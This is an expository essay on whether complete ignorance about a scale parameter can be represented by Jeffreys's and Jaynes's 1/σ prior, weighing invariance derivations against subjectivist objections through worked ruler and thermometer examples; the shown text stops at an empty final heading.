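# Complete ignorance about a scale parameter: is it a coherent state of knowledge?

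## Scale parameters, priors and the question in dispute

A scale parameter is a positive number that sets the typical size of an uncertain quantity, such as the error in an instrument's readings or the time an atom lasts before it decays. Bayesian statisticians, who use probability to express degrees of belief, need a prior distribution over this number before they can learn about it from data. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and the physicist E. T. Jaynes held that knowing nothing about a scale σ is a definite state of knowledge, represented by a prior weight proportional to 1/σ. Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and other subjective Bayesians answered that nobody is ever in that state, and that learning from evidence does not require it.

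### Bayes' theorem

A workshop keeps ten rulers, nine sound and one worn. A sound ruler is off by more than 1 mm in 5% of readings, and the worn one in 50%. Someone picks a ruler at random, measures a steel block of known length, and is off by more than 1 mm. In 1,000 repetitions, a sound ruler would come up about 900 times and give about 45 such misses, while the worn ruler would come up about 100 times and give about 50. So about 50 of every 95 misses come from the worn ruler, and the probability that the chosen ruler is the worn one has risen from 10% to about 53%.

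The 10% is the prior, the belief before the reading. The 53% is the posterior, the belief after it. What carries one to the other is the likelihood: the probability of the observed miss, read as a function of which ruler is in use (50% for the worn one, 5% for a sound one). Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For an unknown θ that can take a continuous range of values, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, write it as

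p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

where y is the data and the integral only makes the total come to one.

Someone who believed that half the rulers were worn would have gone from 50% to 91% on the same miss. The two people agree about the likelihood but differ in the prior, as is usual. Savage, Bartlett and colleagues (1962), in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, note that everyone concerned with an experiment may accept the same likelihood, whereas the prior tends to be "conspicuously personal and vague". Their example is the velocity of neon light in beer, on which anyone could in principle work out the odds they would bet at, but no one could do so with much precision.

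### Location and scale

If errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation σ is about 0.5 mm for the sound ruler and about 1.5 mm for the worn one. Other real rulers could have any positive σ, such as 0.8 mm or 4 mm, so the prior has to be a probability density over the positive numbers.

A scale parameter σ stretches a distribution. The density of an error x is (1/σ)h(x/σ), where h is a fixed shape such as the bell curve. Doubling σ makes the curve twice as wide, and the factor 1/σ halves its height so that the area under it stays at one. A location parameter μ shifts the curve without changing its shape. A ruler's readings involve both parameters and have density (1/σ)h((x − μ)/σ), where μ is the true length, if the ruler has no constant offset, and σ is the typical error.

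The waiting time t until a radioactive atom decays has a distribution with a scale parameter but no location parameter. Its density is λe^(−λt), where λ is the decay rate. Substituting σ = 1/λ gives (1/σ)e^(−t/σ), so the mean lifetime σ is a scale parameter. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies σ by 60 and divides λ by 60, but nothing about the atom changes. On a logarithmic axis the switch is a shift, because it adds ln 60 to ln σ.

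### Why "no opinion" is not simply a flat prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace used uniform priors to express ignorance, but a uniform prior on a scale parameter can express a strong opinion. Suppose a ruler's typical error, σ, lies somewhere between 0 and 100 mm. A uniform prior gives every millimetre the same weight, so it puts 90% probability on a typical error of more than 10 mm, which would be very large for a ruler.

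A log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/σ, gives every tenfold range of σ the same weight. There are four such ranges between 0.01 mm and 100 mm.

| Typical error σ | Flat prior, 0 to 100 mm | Log-uniform prior, 0.01 to 100 mm |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 mm | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 mm | 0.09% | 25% |
| 0.1 to 1 mm | 0.9% | 25% |
| 1 to 10 mm | 9% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 mm | 90% | 25% |

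The two priors still give very different results after one reading. Suppose errors are normal and a single reading of the steel block is off by exactly 1 mm. The probability that σ exceeds 10 mm is then 49% under the flat prior and 7% under the log-uniform prior. More readings would bring the two probabilities together, which is why Kass and Wasserman, in their 1996 review *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, accept standard priors for large samples but call it dangerous to trust any default in small ones.

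Whether a prior is flat also depends on how one describes the unknown. Many statisticians work with the variance σ² rather than σ. A flat prior on σ² from 0 to 10,000 mm² covers the same rulers as before but puts 99% of its weight above σ = 10 mm, where the flat prior on σ had 90%. The log-uniform prior gives 25% either way, and Jeffreys chose it chiefly because it keeps the same form for any power of σ. The same problem arises with discrete options. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example of Glenn Shafer's, in which equal shares give life around the star Sirius a probability of 1/2 if the options are life or no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), written for physicists, calls a prior that is uniform in whatever variable one happens to be using a "really really thoughtless idea", and a dismayingly common one in particle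 physics.

However, the probabilities from the log-uniform prior depend on where the range stops. Lowering the bottom end from 0.01 mm to 0.0001 mm reduces the share above 10 mm from 25% to 17%. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, makes a more basic objection to every prior of this kind, which is that a uniform distribution is as specific an opinion as any other. He remarks that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and that "zero degrees" is itself ambiguous between Celsius and Fahrenheit. He makes the same objection to priors that people derive from invariance, since adopting one also means choosing an opinion.

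### Improper priors

Jeffreys removed the ends of the range and let the prior 1/σ run over all positive numbers. It gives the interval from a to b a weight of ln(b/a), or about 2.3 for each tenfold range. The total weight is infinite because there are infinitely many tenfold ranges in both directions. A prior is called proper if its total weight is finite, so that it can be rescaled to one, and improper if it is infinite.

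An improper prior cannot give a probability that σ exceeds 10 mm. It can still be used to compare ranges, since 1 to 10 mm and 10 to 100 mm have equal weight. Jeffreys thought that, for ignorance over an infinite range, it may be convenient to give certainty the value infinity instead of one, so that ratios of weights stay definite. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, write that this convention does not seem mathematically correct, though it was in keeping with its time.

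Improper priors remain in use because Bayes' theorem often turns them into ordinary probability distributions. For the single reading that was off by 1 mm, prior times likelihood is proportional to σ⁻² exp(−1/(2σ²)), which has a finite total. After rescaling, it puts half its weight above 1.5 mm and 8% above 10 mm. This distribution is a formal posterior, the result of applying the theorem to an improper prior as if it were a probability distribution. Not every improper prior gives a finite total, and a flat prior over all positive σ still has an infinite one after that reading.

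For a location parameter, the formal posterior from an improper prior can look like the limit of posteriors from proper priors. In an example from Sosa and colleagues, n readings with a standard deviation of 1 have average ȳ, and the prior for the true value is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. The posterior mean is (m/τ² + nȳ)/(1/τ² + n). With four readings and τ = 10, the prior guess m has a weight of 0.01 against 4 for the data. As τ grows, the weight on m falls to zero, and the posterior approaches the one that a constant prior over the whole line gives directly. Whether such limits justify the improper prior is a harder question, and the difficulty is clearer with scale parameters.

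### Coherence

Subjective Bayesians tie belief to betting. A person's probability for an event fixes the odds at which they would barely be willing to bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows in two lines how such odds can go wrong:

- Someone believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51, so they will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is true, and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false.
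- They buy both, pay $1.02, and receive exactly $1 whatever happens.

Degrees of belief are coherent when no set of bets, each acceptable given those beliefs, guarantees a loss. Roughly, and for small stakes, coherent beliefs obey the rules of probability.

This is a weak demand, because it concerns only how one person's beliefs fit together, not whether they are sensible. A person who puts 90% on a typical error above 10 mm and a person who puts 25% on it can both be coherent. An improper prior doesn't supply odds to test, because its share of weight above 10 mm is infinity divided by infinity. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* asks "does any of the glow of coherence remain" once something other than personal belief goes into the theorem. Statisticians have devised stricter betting tests that apply to formal posteriors, and some improper priors fail them.

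### The two camps

An objective Bayesian holds that a given state of information fixes one right prior, or at least a standard one. Robert and colleagues credit Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* (1939) with starting the school. Jeffreys held each version at different times. In 1931 he wrote that a proposition has only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By 1955 he was suggesting that scientists might settle on priors by international agreement, as they do on units of measurement. Jaynes held the stronger version, that there is one right prior. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he requires that two people with the same relevant information assign the same prior, and he defines complete ignorance of a location and a scale as a state of knowledge that a shift of location and a change of scale leave unchanged. The 1/σ prior follows from that definition.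 He thought personal opinion belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics. BIPM (1980), a report from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, notes that earlier discussions had usually found no well-defined prior for complete ignorance, and presents Jaynes's analysis as showing that one exists for counts of random events.

For a subjective Bayesian, a prior represents a person's actual opinion and need only be coherent. De Finetti describes probability as the belief a person actually holds, and gives up the search for a uniquely rational starting point to get a theory without gaps. Savage defended the same view in a 1959 lecture to statisticians in London, which he and his colleagues published. He argued that people can use data to modify their opinions but never to establish which opinion is justified, and that whatever objectivity science has comes from the tendency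 of different opinions to converge as evidence accumulates. Jaynes considered it a defect that the theory allows many priors for one state of knowledge, whereas Savage thought this accurately described how people reason.

### Three questions that people run together

The question of whether complete ignorance of a scale is coherent can mean at least three things: whether anyone is ever completely ignorant of a scale, whether a prior can represent such a state consistently, and whether reasoning from evidence requires it.

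The subjectivists have the easier case on the factual question of whether anyone is ever that ignorant. Savage and colleagues point out that a person holding a potato, even one tempted to say that they know nothing about its weight, could put enough postage on it to be fairly sure that it would not come back, without overpaying by 500 per cent. D'Agostini (1998), in *Jeffreys Priors versus Experienced Physicist Priors*, makes a similar argument about the errors of everyday measurement. Jaynes concedes much of this, admitting that a change of scale from an atom to a galaxy does not turn any problem of earthly concern into an equivalent one. But he thinks that rejecting complete ignorance because it does not "exist" is as absurd as rejecting Euclid's geometry because there are no physical points.

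That reply works only if the idealization is consistent. Points are acceptable in geometry because the rules for them do not contradict one another, and the same has to be shown for complete ignorance. According to the London lecture, nobody had satisfactorily defined "know nothing". Jeffreys's response, which Kass and Wasserman record, was "but who needs a definition?" Jaynes did supply a definition, and it can fail in ways unrelated to psychology. It might give different priors for the same quantity in different experiments. Two calculations that both look valid might also reach different answers from the same data, because the prior's total is infinite.

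The two sides disagree most about whether inference needs such a state. For Jaynes, complete ignorance is as natural a part of inference as zero is of arithmetic, since prior information must be added to something. Subjectivists start with whatever opinion they have and revise it, so they don't need a state of complete ignorance. They can hold this view and still accept that the 1/σ prior is free of contradiction, or even use it. Savage thought Jeffreys's constant prior for a location was a valuable approximation to many people's real opinions, but that Jeffreys was wrong to present it as exact. By 1996, according to Kass and Wasserman, most work on such priors treated them as conventions, like the default settings in a computer package, and people rarely defended one as truly free of information. If the 1/σ prior is only a convention, even decades of good answers would not support the idea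 that it describes ignorance.

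## Measurements with an unknown centre and an unknown error: the derivation from invariance

### Jeffreys's argument from powers

In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) gives two rules for a parameter of unknown magnitude. A parameter that can lie anywhere on the real line or in a finite range gets a uniform prior. One that can lie anywhere between zero and infinity gets the log-uniform prior. He presents the rules as a formal way of expressing ignorance and adds that they don't describe how often real parameters fall in a given range.

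His chief argument for the second rule is that physicists may describe one unknown by different powers of it. In his example, which Robert and colleagues quote, some methods of measuring the charge of an electron give e and others give e². Suppose one person puts the weight dσ/σ on each small range dσ, and another works with φ = σ^m. Since ln φ = m ln σ,

dφ/φ = m dσ/σ.

The two priors have the same form. The factor m has no effect, because only ratios of weights matter in an improper prior.

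Robert and colleagues point out that Lhoste had made the same argument in 1923, and that it works only when σ is replaced by one of its powers. If σ is a pure number, e^σ − 1 is also positive whenever σ is, but rewriting the prior 1/σ in terms of that quantity gives it a quite different form. They grant that powers have a special status in physics, since the square of a length has a meaningful unit and the arctangent of a length does not.

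### The general rule and its failure

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, published a rule that works for any smooth change of parameter. It uses the distance between probability distributions, which does not depend on their labels. Error curves with σ = 1 mm and σ = 1.01 mm are close together, and telling them apart would take many readings. For a small change dθ in a parameter θ, the distance is proportional to I(θ)dθ², where I(θ) is the Fisher information, the average square of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ. The rule sets the prior proportional to √I(θ), so that two ranges get equal weight if they contain the same number of distinguishable steps.

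For normal errors x around a known centre, the log-likelihood is −ln σ − x²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its slope with respect to σ is (x²/σ² − 1)/σ, and the average square of that slope is 2/σ². The square root is proportional to 1/σ, so the general rule agrees with the argument from powers. A 1% change in σ is as hard to detect when σ is 1 mm as when it is 100 mm. If σ is known and the centre μ is not, the information is 1/σ² for every μ, so the prior on μ is flat.

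Jeffreys' rule becomes problematic when the centre and the error σ are both unknown. The Fisher information is then a matrix, and the rule takes the square root of its determinant. For the normal distribution the determinant is (1/σ²)(2/σ²), so the prior is proportional to 1/σ² instead of the 1/σ that applies when the centre is known. The extra factor of 1/σ comes from the number of distinguishable centres. A given millimetre contains ten times as many when σ is 0.1 mm as when it is 1 mm, so the prior gives more weight to small errors.

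Jeffreys called the consequences "unacceptable" because each additional unknown centre brings in another factor of 1/σ. Kass and Wasserman illustrate this with 30 observations. Under the general rule, someone who uses them to estimate ten separate means is no more uncertain about each one, for a given sample mean and pooled variance, than someone who estimates a single mean. The usual t distribution for a mean has 29 degrees of freedom when one mean is estimated and 20 when ten are, because estimating more means uses up more of the data. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a wider spread. The general rule gives 30 degrees of freedom in both cases.

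The estimate of σ is also biased. Suppose a workshop measures 1,000 steel blocks of unknown length twice each, with a ruler whose true σ is 0.5 mm. The general rule gives the prior 1/σ^1001, and the posterior for σ concentrates near 0.35 mm. Measuring more blocks would narrow the posterior without moving it closer to 0.5 mm. Robert and colleagues derive this bias for any number of readings per block. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, lists it among the general rule's problems with nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that an analyst must allow for but does not want to estimate. He finds that the rule has many optimality properties when there is only one unknown.

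Jeffreys therefore made an exception for laws with a location and a scale, for which he had claimed only "a somewhat restricted type of invariance" in 1946. He argued that the true value and the typical error usually give no appreciable information about each other, so their joint prior should be the product of a flat prior for μ and a 1/σ prior for σ. The exception restores the 1/σ prior and gives sensible answers for the blocks, but it rests on what he calls a "previous judgement of irrelevance", which a subjectivist could fairly call an opinion about the instrument.

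### From ignorance to convention

Jeffreys also considered results when making the choice. In summing up, he says that the general rule is consistent but sometimes gives answers that "appear to differ too far from current practice", and that modified forms are then available. In the preface he doubts that the general rule is the only consistent one, or even the best.

This fits Jeffreys's later view of priors as conventions. Kass and Wasserman trace the change through his revisions. The 1948 edition of *Theory of Probability* says that "in a different world" the International Research Council would decide the matter, and by 1957 he had dropped the strict statement of 1931 from his *Scientific Inference*. He still believed in an initial stage at which an investigator has no opinion, but he no longer claimed that logic supplies only one way to represent it.

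If the prior is a convention, the poor estimates 1/σ² gives are reason enough to replace it. But anyone who thinks the prior describes a definite state of knowledge would also have to show that 1/σ² misdescribes that state.

### Jaynes's derivation for the error alone

Jaynes wanted that stronger result. He thought the argument from powers was a step in the right direction but required the wrong kind of invariance. The rules of probability determine how to rewrite a prior for a new parameter so that each range keeps its weight, but not which parameter should have the flat prior or the 1/σ prior.

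He started from the demand that we assign the same prior whenever we have the same information. He thought it "psychologically impossible to quarrel with" this demand, and admitted that it might look too trivial to have any consequences. It has consequences once someone specifies which problems count as the same.

The older principle of indifference assigns equal probability to events when there is no reason to favour one over another. The resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the events, as the example of life around Sirius showed. Jaynes instead applies indifference to whole problems. He argues that if a change of scale could make a problem look different to someone, that person must have known something about the absolute scale. Complete ignorance of scale is then the state in which the original problem and the rescaled one are equivalent.

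If the ruler's centre is known, only σ is unknown. The errors x have density (1/σ)h(x/σ), and the prior on σ is f(σ).

1. Multiply every length by a, which could be a switch from one unit to another. The errors become x' = ax and the scale becomes σ' = aσ. The density of x' is (1/σ')h(x'/σ'), which has the same form as before.
2. Let g be the prior on σ'. It has to give each range the weight that the range had before, so f(σ)dσ = g(σ')dσ'. Since dσ' = a dσ, this means f(σ) = a g(aσ).
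3. Someone completely ignorant of the scale is in the same position in both problems, so f and g must be the same function. Hence f(σ) = a f(aσ) for every positive a.
4. Setting σ = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a. The prior is proportional to 1/σ.

For example, the equation implies that the range from 1 to 2 mm has the same weight as the range from 1 to 2 inches, which is 25.4 to 50.8 mm. Jaynes derives the same form for the rate of random events by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds.

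But step 3 assumes more than it appears to. Multiplying an improper prior by a constant changes no conclusion, and Jeffreys already relied on this when he ignored the factor m. So it would seem enough for f and g to be proportional. Kass and Wasserman discuss this weaker condition, which statisticians call relative invariance, and note that far more priors satisfy it. For σ alone, every power of σ does, including the flat prior. The flat prior gives 2 to 4 mm twice the weight of 1 to 2 mm, and 2 to 4 inches twice the weight of 1 to 2 inches, so a change of units makes no difference to someone using it.

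The flat prior favours large errors over small ones, and strict equality rules that out. Having no such preference is a reasonable part of knowing nothing about σ, but it doesn't follow from indifference to units. Jeffreys's argument can supply the missing step. Among the powers of σ, only 1/σ keeps its form when σ² or 1/σ replaces σ. This argument still needs the change of units, because (ln σ)²/σ also keeps its form when a power of σ replaces σ. Together, the two requirements leave only 1/σ, even if the priors need only be proportional rather than equal.

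### Why being positive is not enough

Jeffreys had stated his rule for parameters that can take any value from zero to infinity. Jaynes gives an example to show that this is too broad. Let μ be a location parameter, so that invariance under a shift of origin gives it a flat prior, and define a new parameter θ by μ = θ − 1/θ. As θ runs over the positive numbers, μ runs over the whole line. Since dμ = (1 + 1/θ²)dθ, the flat prior on μ becomes 1 + 1/θ² on θ, which contradicts the 1/θ that Jeffreys's rule would give. The range of θ from 10 to 100 then has about nine times the weight of the range from 1 to 10, whereas the 1/θ prior would give them equal weight.

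On this account, the prior 1/σ is justified because σ stretches a distribution. Whether a parameter does this depends on how it enters the distribution of the data, and some familiar quantities are hard to classify. The length of a steel block is positive, but it shifts a ruler's readings rather than stretching them. Length also has a natural zero, so shifting the origin is less obviously harmless than changing the unit. If we require only that a change of unit make no difference, the prior 1/(μσ) for length μ and error σ satisfies the strict equation. The factor 1/μ barely matters for a block of about 100 mm and readings good to a millimetre, but requiring invariance does not remove it.

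### The centre and the error together

A thermometer is a cleaner case for two unknowns, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. Let μ be the true temperature of a bath and σ the typical error of the thermometer, both unknown. Jaynes changes the problem by setting

μ' = μ + b, σ' = aσ, x' − μ' = a(x − μ).

The density of the new readings keeps its form, (1/σ')h((x' − μ')/σ'). The first equation shifts the temperature without stretching it and the second stretches the error, so a small area dμ dσ becomes a dμ dσ. Equal weights and equal priors then require

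f(μ,σ) = a f(μ + b, aσ).

Setting a = 1 in this equation shows that f does not change when μ shifts by any b, so f depends on σ alone. The equation then reduces to the one for a single scale parameter, whose solution is a constant divided by σ. The shift is needed because, as Jaynes notes, the change of scale alone would give k(μ)/σ for an arbitrary function k.

But switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a different operation. It multiplies the temperature as well as the error by 1.8 and then adds 32 to the temperature:

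x' = ax + b, μ' = aμ + b, σ' = aσ.

Now both unknowns stretch, the area grows by a², and the equation is

f(μ,σ) = a² f(aμ + b, aσ).

As before, setting a = 1 shows that the prior does not depend on μ. The remaining function of σ, call it k, satisfies k(σ) = a² k(aσ), and setting σ = 1 gives k(a) = k(1)/a². The prior is therefore proportional to 1/σ², which is the prior Jeffreys rejected.

| | Jaynes's change | Change of unit and origin |
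|---|---|---|
| True temperature, 20 °C | 20 + 32 = 52 | 1.8 × 20 + 32 = 68 |
| Typical error, 0.5 °C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reading, 20.5 °C | 52.9 | 68.9 |
| Growth in area | a | a² |
| Prior | 1/σ | 1/σ² |

*The figures use a = 1.8 and b = 32.*

The first column describes a second experiment, at a temperature 32 degrees higher, with a thermometer whose errors are 1.8 times as large. It is not the same bath in other units, because the change stretches the readings about μ, and nobody could calculate the reading of 52.9 from 20.5 without knowing the true temperature. A person who knows nothing about the temperature or the thermometer may well be indifferent between the two experiments, but that is a substantive claim about their knowledge and does not follow from the fact that units are arbitrary.

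Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, press this objection. They derive 1/σ² from the ordinary change of unit and origin, and argue that altering the transformation to avoid it gives up the original reason for linking ignorance to shifts and changes of scale. They don't defend 1/σ² either. Someone who starts with that prior and then learns the true temperature exactly is left with a prior of 1/σ² for σ, whereas someone who knew the temperature from the start would have used 1/σ. The two people have the same information but disagree about σ. If one reading is off by exactly 1 degree and errors are normal, the probability that σ exceeds 10 degrees is 0.5% for the first person and 8% for the second.

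This violates Jaynes's own requirement that the same information get the same prior. The joint prior 1/σ does not have this problem, so the argument counts against the most natural derivation but in favour of his answer. Podobnik and Živko conclude that no prior probability represents complete ignorance. They replace the prior with what they call a consistency factor, which multiplies the likelihood as a prior would but need not behave like a probability and is fixed only up to a constant.

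That free constant also matters outside their theory. A person who uses 1/σ in Celsius and switches to Fahrenheit gets 1/σ' divided by 1.8, which gives the same posterior. If the two priors need only be proportional, invariance under an ordinary change of unit and origin permits every power of σ and no other prior. Requiring agreement with the case of a known temperature then selects 1/σ, without stretching readings about an unknown centre. This route is better than the one Jaynes took, though it depends on the result for σ alone and on whatever supports that result.

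Jaynes could also reply that the two calculations concern different states of knowledge. He holds that a set of transformations large enough to fix the prior exhaustively describes a state of knowledge, and that "complete initial ignorance" without such a set is too vague to define a mathematical problem. This reply is consistent, but it implies that someone who reports knowing nothing about a temperature and an error has not yet said which of the two states they are in. Nor is it obvious that either state should be called "complete" ignorance.

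### Other defences of 1/σ

Most statisticians who use invariant priors prefer 1/σ, and Kass and Wasserman collect their reasons. One is a second symmetry, which comes from the freedom to choose the standard curve that z follows when a reading is written as x = μ + σz. One person may define σ as the standard deviation, another as the distance within which half the errors fall. Replacing z by b + az turns the pair (μ, σ) into (μ + bσ, aσ). This multiplies the area by a, not a², so the strict equation gives 1/σ. Mathematicians call this prior the right Haar measure, and 1/σ², which comes from changing x, the left Haar measure. Villegas argued in 1981 for the right Haar measure on the grounds that a prior should not depend on which member of a family of distributions someone picks as the standard.

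The argument has the same weakness as before, because 1/σ² also changes only by a constant factor under a change of standard curve. The remaining defences concern the results the priors give when combined with data. Stone proved that an invariant posterior is a limit, in a certain probabilistic sense, of posteriors from proper priors only if it comes from the right Haar measure. Berger showed that this measure gives the best decision rule among those that share the symmetry of the problem. Chang and Villegas found that its posterior probabilities match frequencies in repeated sampling.

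Two readings are enough to show that match. Suppose the thermometer gives 20.2 °C and 20.6 °C and errors are normal. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior density of the true temperature μ is proportional to 1/(0.2² + (μ − 20.4)²), and the probability that μ lies between the readings is exactly 50%. With 1/σ², that expression is raised to the power 3/2, and the probability is 71%. Each reading is equally likely to fall above or below μ, so in repeated pairs μ lies between the two readings half the time, whatever μ and σ are. A person who used 1/σ² and reported 71% for every pair would therefore be overconfident.

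The 50% is an average over all the pairs of readings that a thermometer might produce. This average gives a good reason to choose 1/σ over 1/σ² if one cannot tell whether a gap of 0.4 degrees is large or small for this instrument. Someone who knows that such thermometers are usually off by several degrees would see that these two readings happen to be close together and put the probability well below 50%.

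## A page measured twice: the objection that nobody is completely ignorant

The 1/σ prior looks much worse with an ordinary ruler than it did with the thermometer. D'Agostini, in *Overcoming priors anxiety*, imagines someone who measures a page twice, gets readings 0.3 mm apart, and wants an interval that contains the true size with 99.9% probability. The 1/σ prior gives an interval so wide that "any carpenter would laugh". D'Agostini finds it hard to think of a real measurement that the prior would suit, because people who measure things already have some idea of the error they might make.

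### The interval from two readings

Suppose the page is a sheet of A4 paper and the two readings of its length are 296.9 mm and 297.2 mm. Let x̄ be their average and d half the gap between them, 0.15 mm. If errors are normal, the likelihood is proportional to

σ⁻² exp(−[d² + (μ − x̄)²]/σ²).

Multiplying by 1/σ and integrating over σ gives a posterior density for the true length μ of the same form as for the thermometer, proportional to

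1/(d² + (μ − x̄)²).

This is the Student distribution with one degree of freedom. Half its weight lies within 0.15 mm of the average, but its tails fall off so slowly that an interval with 99.9% of the weight extends 636.6 times as far, about 9.5 cm on each side. The full interval is therefore 19 cm wide, not 9.5 cm as D'Agostini says. Someone who relied on this result could be 99.9% sure only that the sheet is between about 20 and 39 cm long. They would also have to assign a probability of about 1 in 6,000 to a negative length.

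D'Agostini's example of a realistic prior is for someone who expects a typical error of 1 mm, would not be surprised by 0.5 or 2 mm, and rules out a thousandth of a millimetre or 10 cm. He makes ln σ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4, where σ is in millimetres. This puts about two thirds of the weight between 0.7 and 1.5 mm. Combined with a flat prior on μ, it gives much narrower intervals at the 99.9% level:

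| Assumption about σ | 50% interval | 95% interval | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/σ | ±0.15 mm | ±1.9 mm | ±95 mm |
| D'Agostini's prior | ±0.4 mm | ±1.5 mm | ±3.5 mm |
| σ is exactly 1 mm | ±0.5 mm | ±1.4 mm | ±2.3 mm |

The 1/σ prior gives the widest interval at 99.9% but the narrowest at 50%, so it isn't simply more cautious. Someone who uses it can judge the ruler only by the 0.3 mm gap between the readings, and concludes that σ is equally likely to be above or below 0.31 mm. Someone who expects errors of about 1 mm knows that one pair of readings in six would agree at least this well by chance. The probability that the true length lies between the two readings is 50% under the 1/σ prior and about 21% under D'Agostini's.

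The 99.9% interval is huge because the 1/σ prior allows for very bad rulers. Even after the two readings, this prior leaves a 1.7% probability that the ruler's typical error exceeds 1 cm and a 0.17% probability that it exceeds 10 cm. A carpenter would dismiss both possibilities before measuring anything.

D'Agostini's prior is somewhat narrower than his description of the ruler implies. He writes that even errors of 0.2 or 4 mm would look possible, but his prior gives errors outside that range a total probability of only about 3 in 10,000. Doubling the standard deviation of ln σ to 0.8 raises this probability to 6% and widens the 99.9% interval to about ±6 mm. This is still a sixteenth of the width of the Student interval, so his objection does not depend on the exact prior.

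The objection depends on there being very few readings. If the readings have a sample standard deviation of 1 mm, the 99.9% interval from the 1/σ prior is ±450 mm for two readings, ±18 mm for three, ±3.9 mm for five and ±1.5 mm for ten. For someone who knows that σ is 1 mm, the interval would be ±1.5 mm for five readings and ±1.0 mm for ten. Savage recommended the Student distribution for weighing a potato on a balance of "highly unknown" error, but expected it to be a good approximation only after four or five weighings.

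### What people know before they measure

D'Agostini's broader argument is that choosing an instrument already expresses a belief about σ, before the first reading. A person who wants to know the size of a page chooses a ruler rather than a car's odometer because the ruler's range and resolution suit the job and they trust its past performance. A prior that gives errors of 1 to 10 micrometres the same weight as errors of 10 to 100 cm contradicts the reason for choosing the ruler.

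People also learn about the error while they measure. According to D'Agostini, many apparently single measurements consist of several quick observations. Someone using a ruler checks a few times that the zero mark lines up with the edge, and someone using a balance waits for the display to settle. Experts use this information without noticing it, and standard formulas have no way to include it.

After a single reading x, the 1/σ prior gives no interval for μ, because the formal posterior is proportional to 1/|x − μ|, which has an infinite integral. Yet a carpenter would be willing to bet on the length of a board after measuring it once. D'Agostini's prior for σ would give a 99.9% interval of about ±6 mm. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, which he cites in support, allows laboratories to estimate an error by "scientific judgement" from earlier data, experience of the instrument,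 the manufacturer's specifications or calibration certificates. It states that such estimates rest on degrees of belief.

D'Agostini suspects that people use the prior, despite its poor fit, for two reasons they seldom state. One is that the mathematics is easy, and he compares this to a drunk looking for a lost key under the streetlamp. The other is that the result agrees with a standard non-Bayesian method, which some Bayesians find reassuring. He adds that physicists, as far as he knows, don't use the Student distribution, perhaps because of results like the one for the page. These suspicions are weak evidence about whether the prior is right, since people can adopt a sound method for poor reasons. The match with frequencies is also a real merit, as in the thermometer example, but only for someone who cannot judge whether the gap is small for the instrument, and the person holding the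 ruler can judge that.

D'Agostini doesn't expect laboratories to calculate with his prior every time they report a couple of readings. He would rather ask the expert for limits within which they would bet the true value lies. He argues that with only a few observations, what the expert already knows matters more than the scatter of the data. An expert's guess at the error may be wrong by 20% or even 50%, but D'Agostini thinks this seldom spoils a measurement. For two readings of a page, even a guess wrong by half would do far less damage than the Student interval.

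### Whether anyone starts from ignorance

One could accept all this about rulers and still think that knowledge has to begin somewhere. In a draft of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes called complete ignorance the "natural starting point" for translating several pieces of prior information into a prior. D'Agostini (2000), in *Role and Meaning of Subjective Probability*, asks whether that state exists at conception or at birth, and how much information a person's DNA already encodes by then.

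The objection that nobody is completely ignorant has force if complete ignorance is supposed to be a moment in somebody's life. Jeffreys's initial stage, at which an investigator has no opinion, sounds like such a moment. Jaynes can instead treat complete ignorance as a step in a calculation. An accountant can start a column of figures at zero even if the firm has never had an empty bank account, and someone can ask what prior would remain if they set aside all their information about size. Whether that question has one answer is a mathematical problem, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever been completely ignorant.

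D'Agostini's second objection does apply to the calculation. Jaynes demands that the same information get the same prior. D'Agostini calls this naive and of little practical relevance, because no two brains are identical and so no two people are ever in the same state of knowledge. But he accepts that people can agree on a probability if they share a "real or conventional" state of information. Two analysts could write a list of what they will take as given and reason from that alone. Jaynes's requirement applies to the list, even if neither analyst's full opinion matches it.

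The philosopher of science John Norton objects that the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives must add up to one, so they cannot express ignorance about every outcome at once. He concludes that Jaynes's "ignorance prior" is at best a partial one. The 1/σ prior has no finite total, but its weights are still additive. It gives errors from 1 to 100 mm twice the weight of errors from 100 to 1,000 mm, and someone with no opinion would have no reason to weight them that way. Jaynes's definition covers only ignorance of absolute size, which is less than the word "complete" suggests.

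Jeffreys answered Savage's complaint about the phrase "know nothing" by asking who needs a definition. Kass and Wasserman take him to mean that conventional rules are enough and that the theory's axioms don't require a formal definition of ignorance.

Given that reply, Jeffreys does not have to show that anyone is ever completely ignorant. But a convention for cases of ignorance needs a test for identifying those cases. Without one, the rule permits a person to apply it to an ordinary ruler and get an interval of ±9.5 cm.

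Jaynes's definition provides a test for complete ignorance, because a change of scale must make no difference to someone in that state. If every length in the example is multiplied by 1,000, the page becomes 297 metres long and the readings are 30 cm apart, which anyone would notice. The person with the ruler is therefore not in the state that the 1/σ prior represents. The example refutes the common practice of using that prior despite knowing something about the scale, which is D'Agostini's main target, but it does not show that Jaynes's definition is inconsistent.

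### Euclid's points and the number zero

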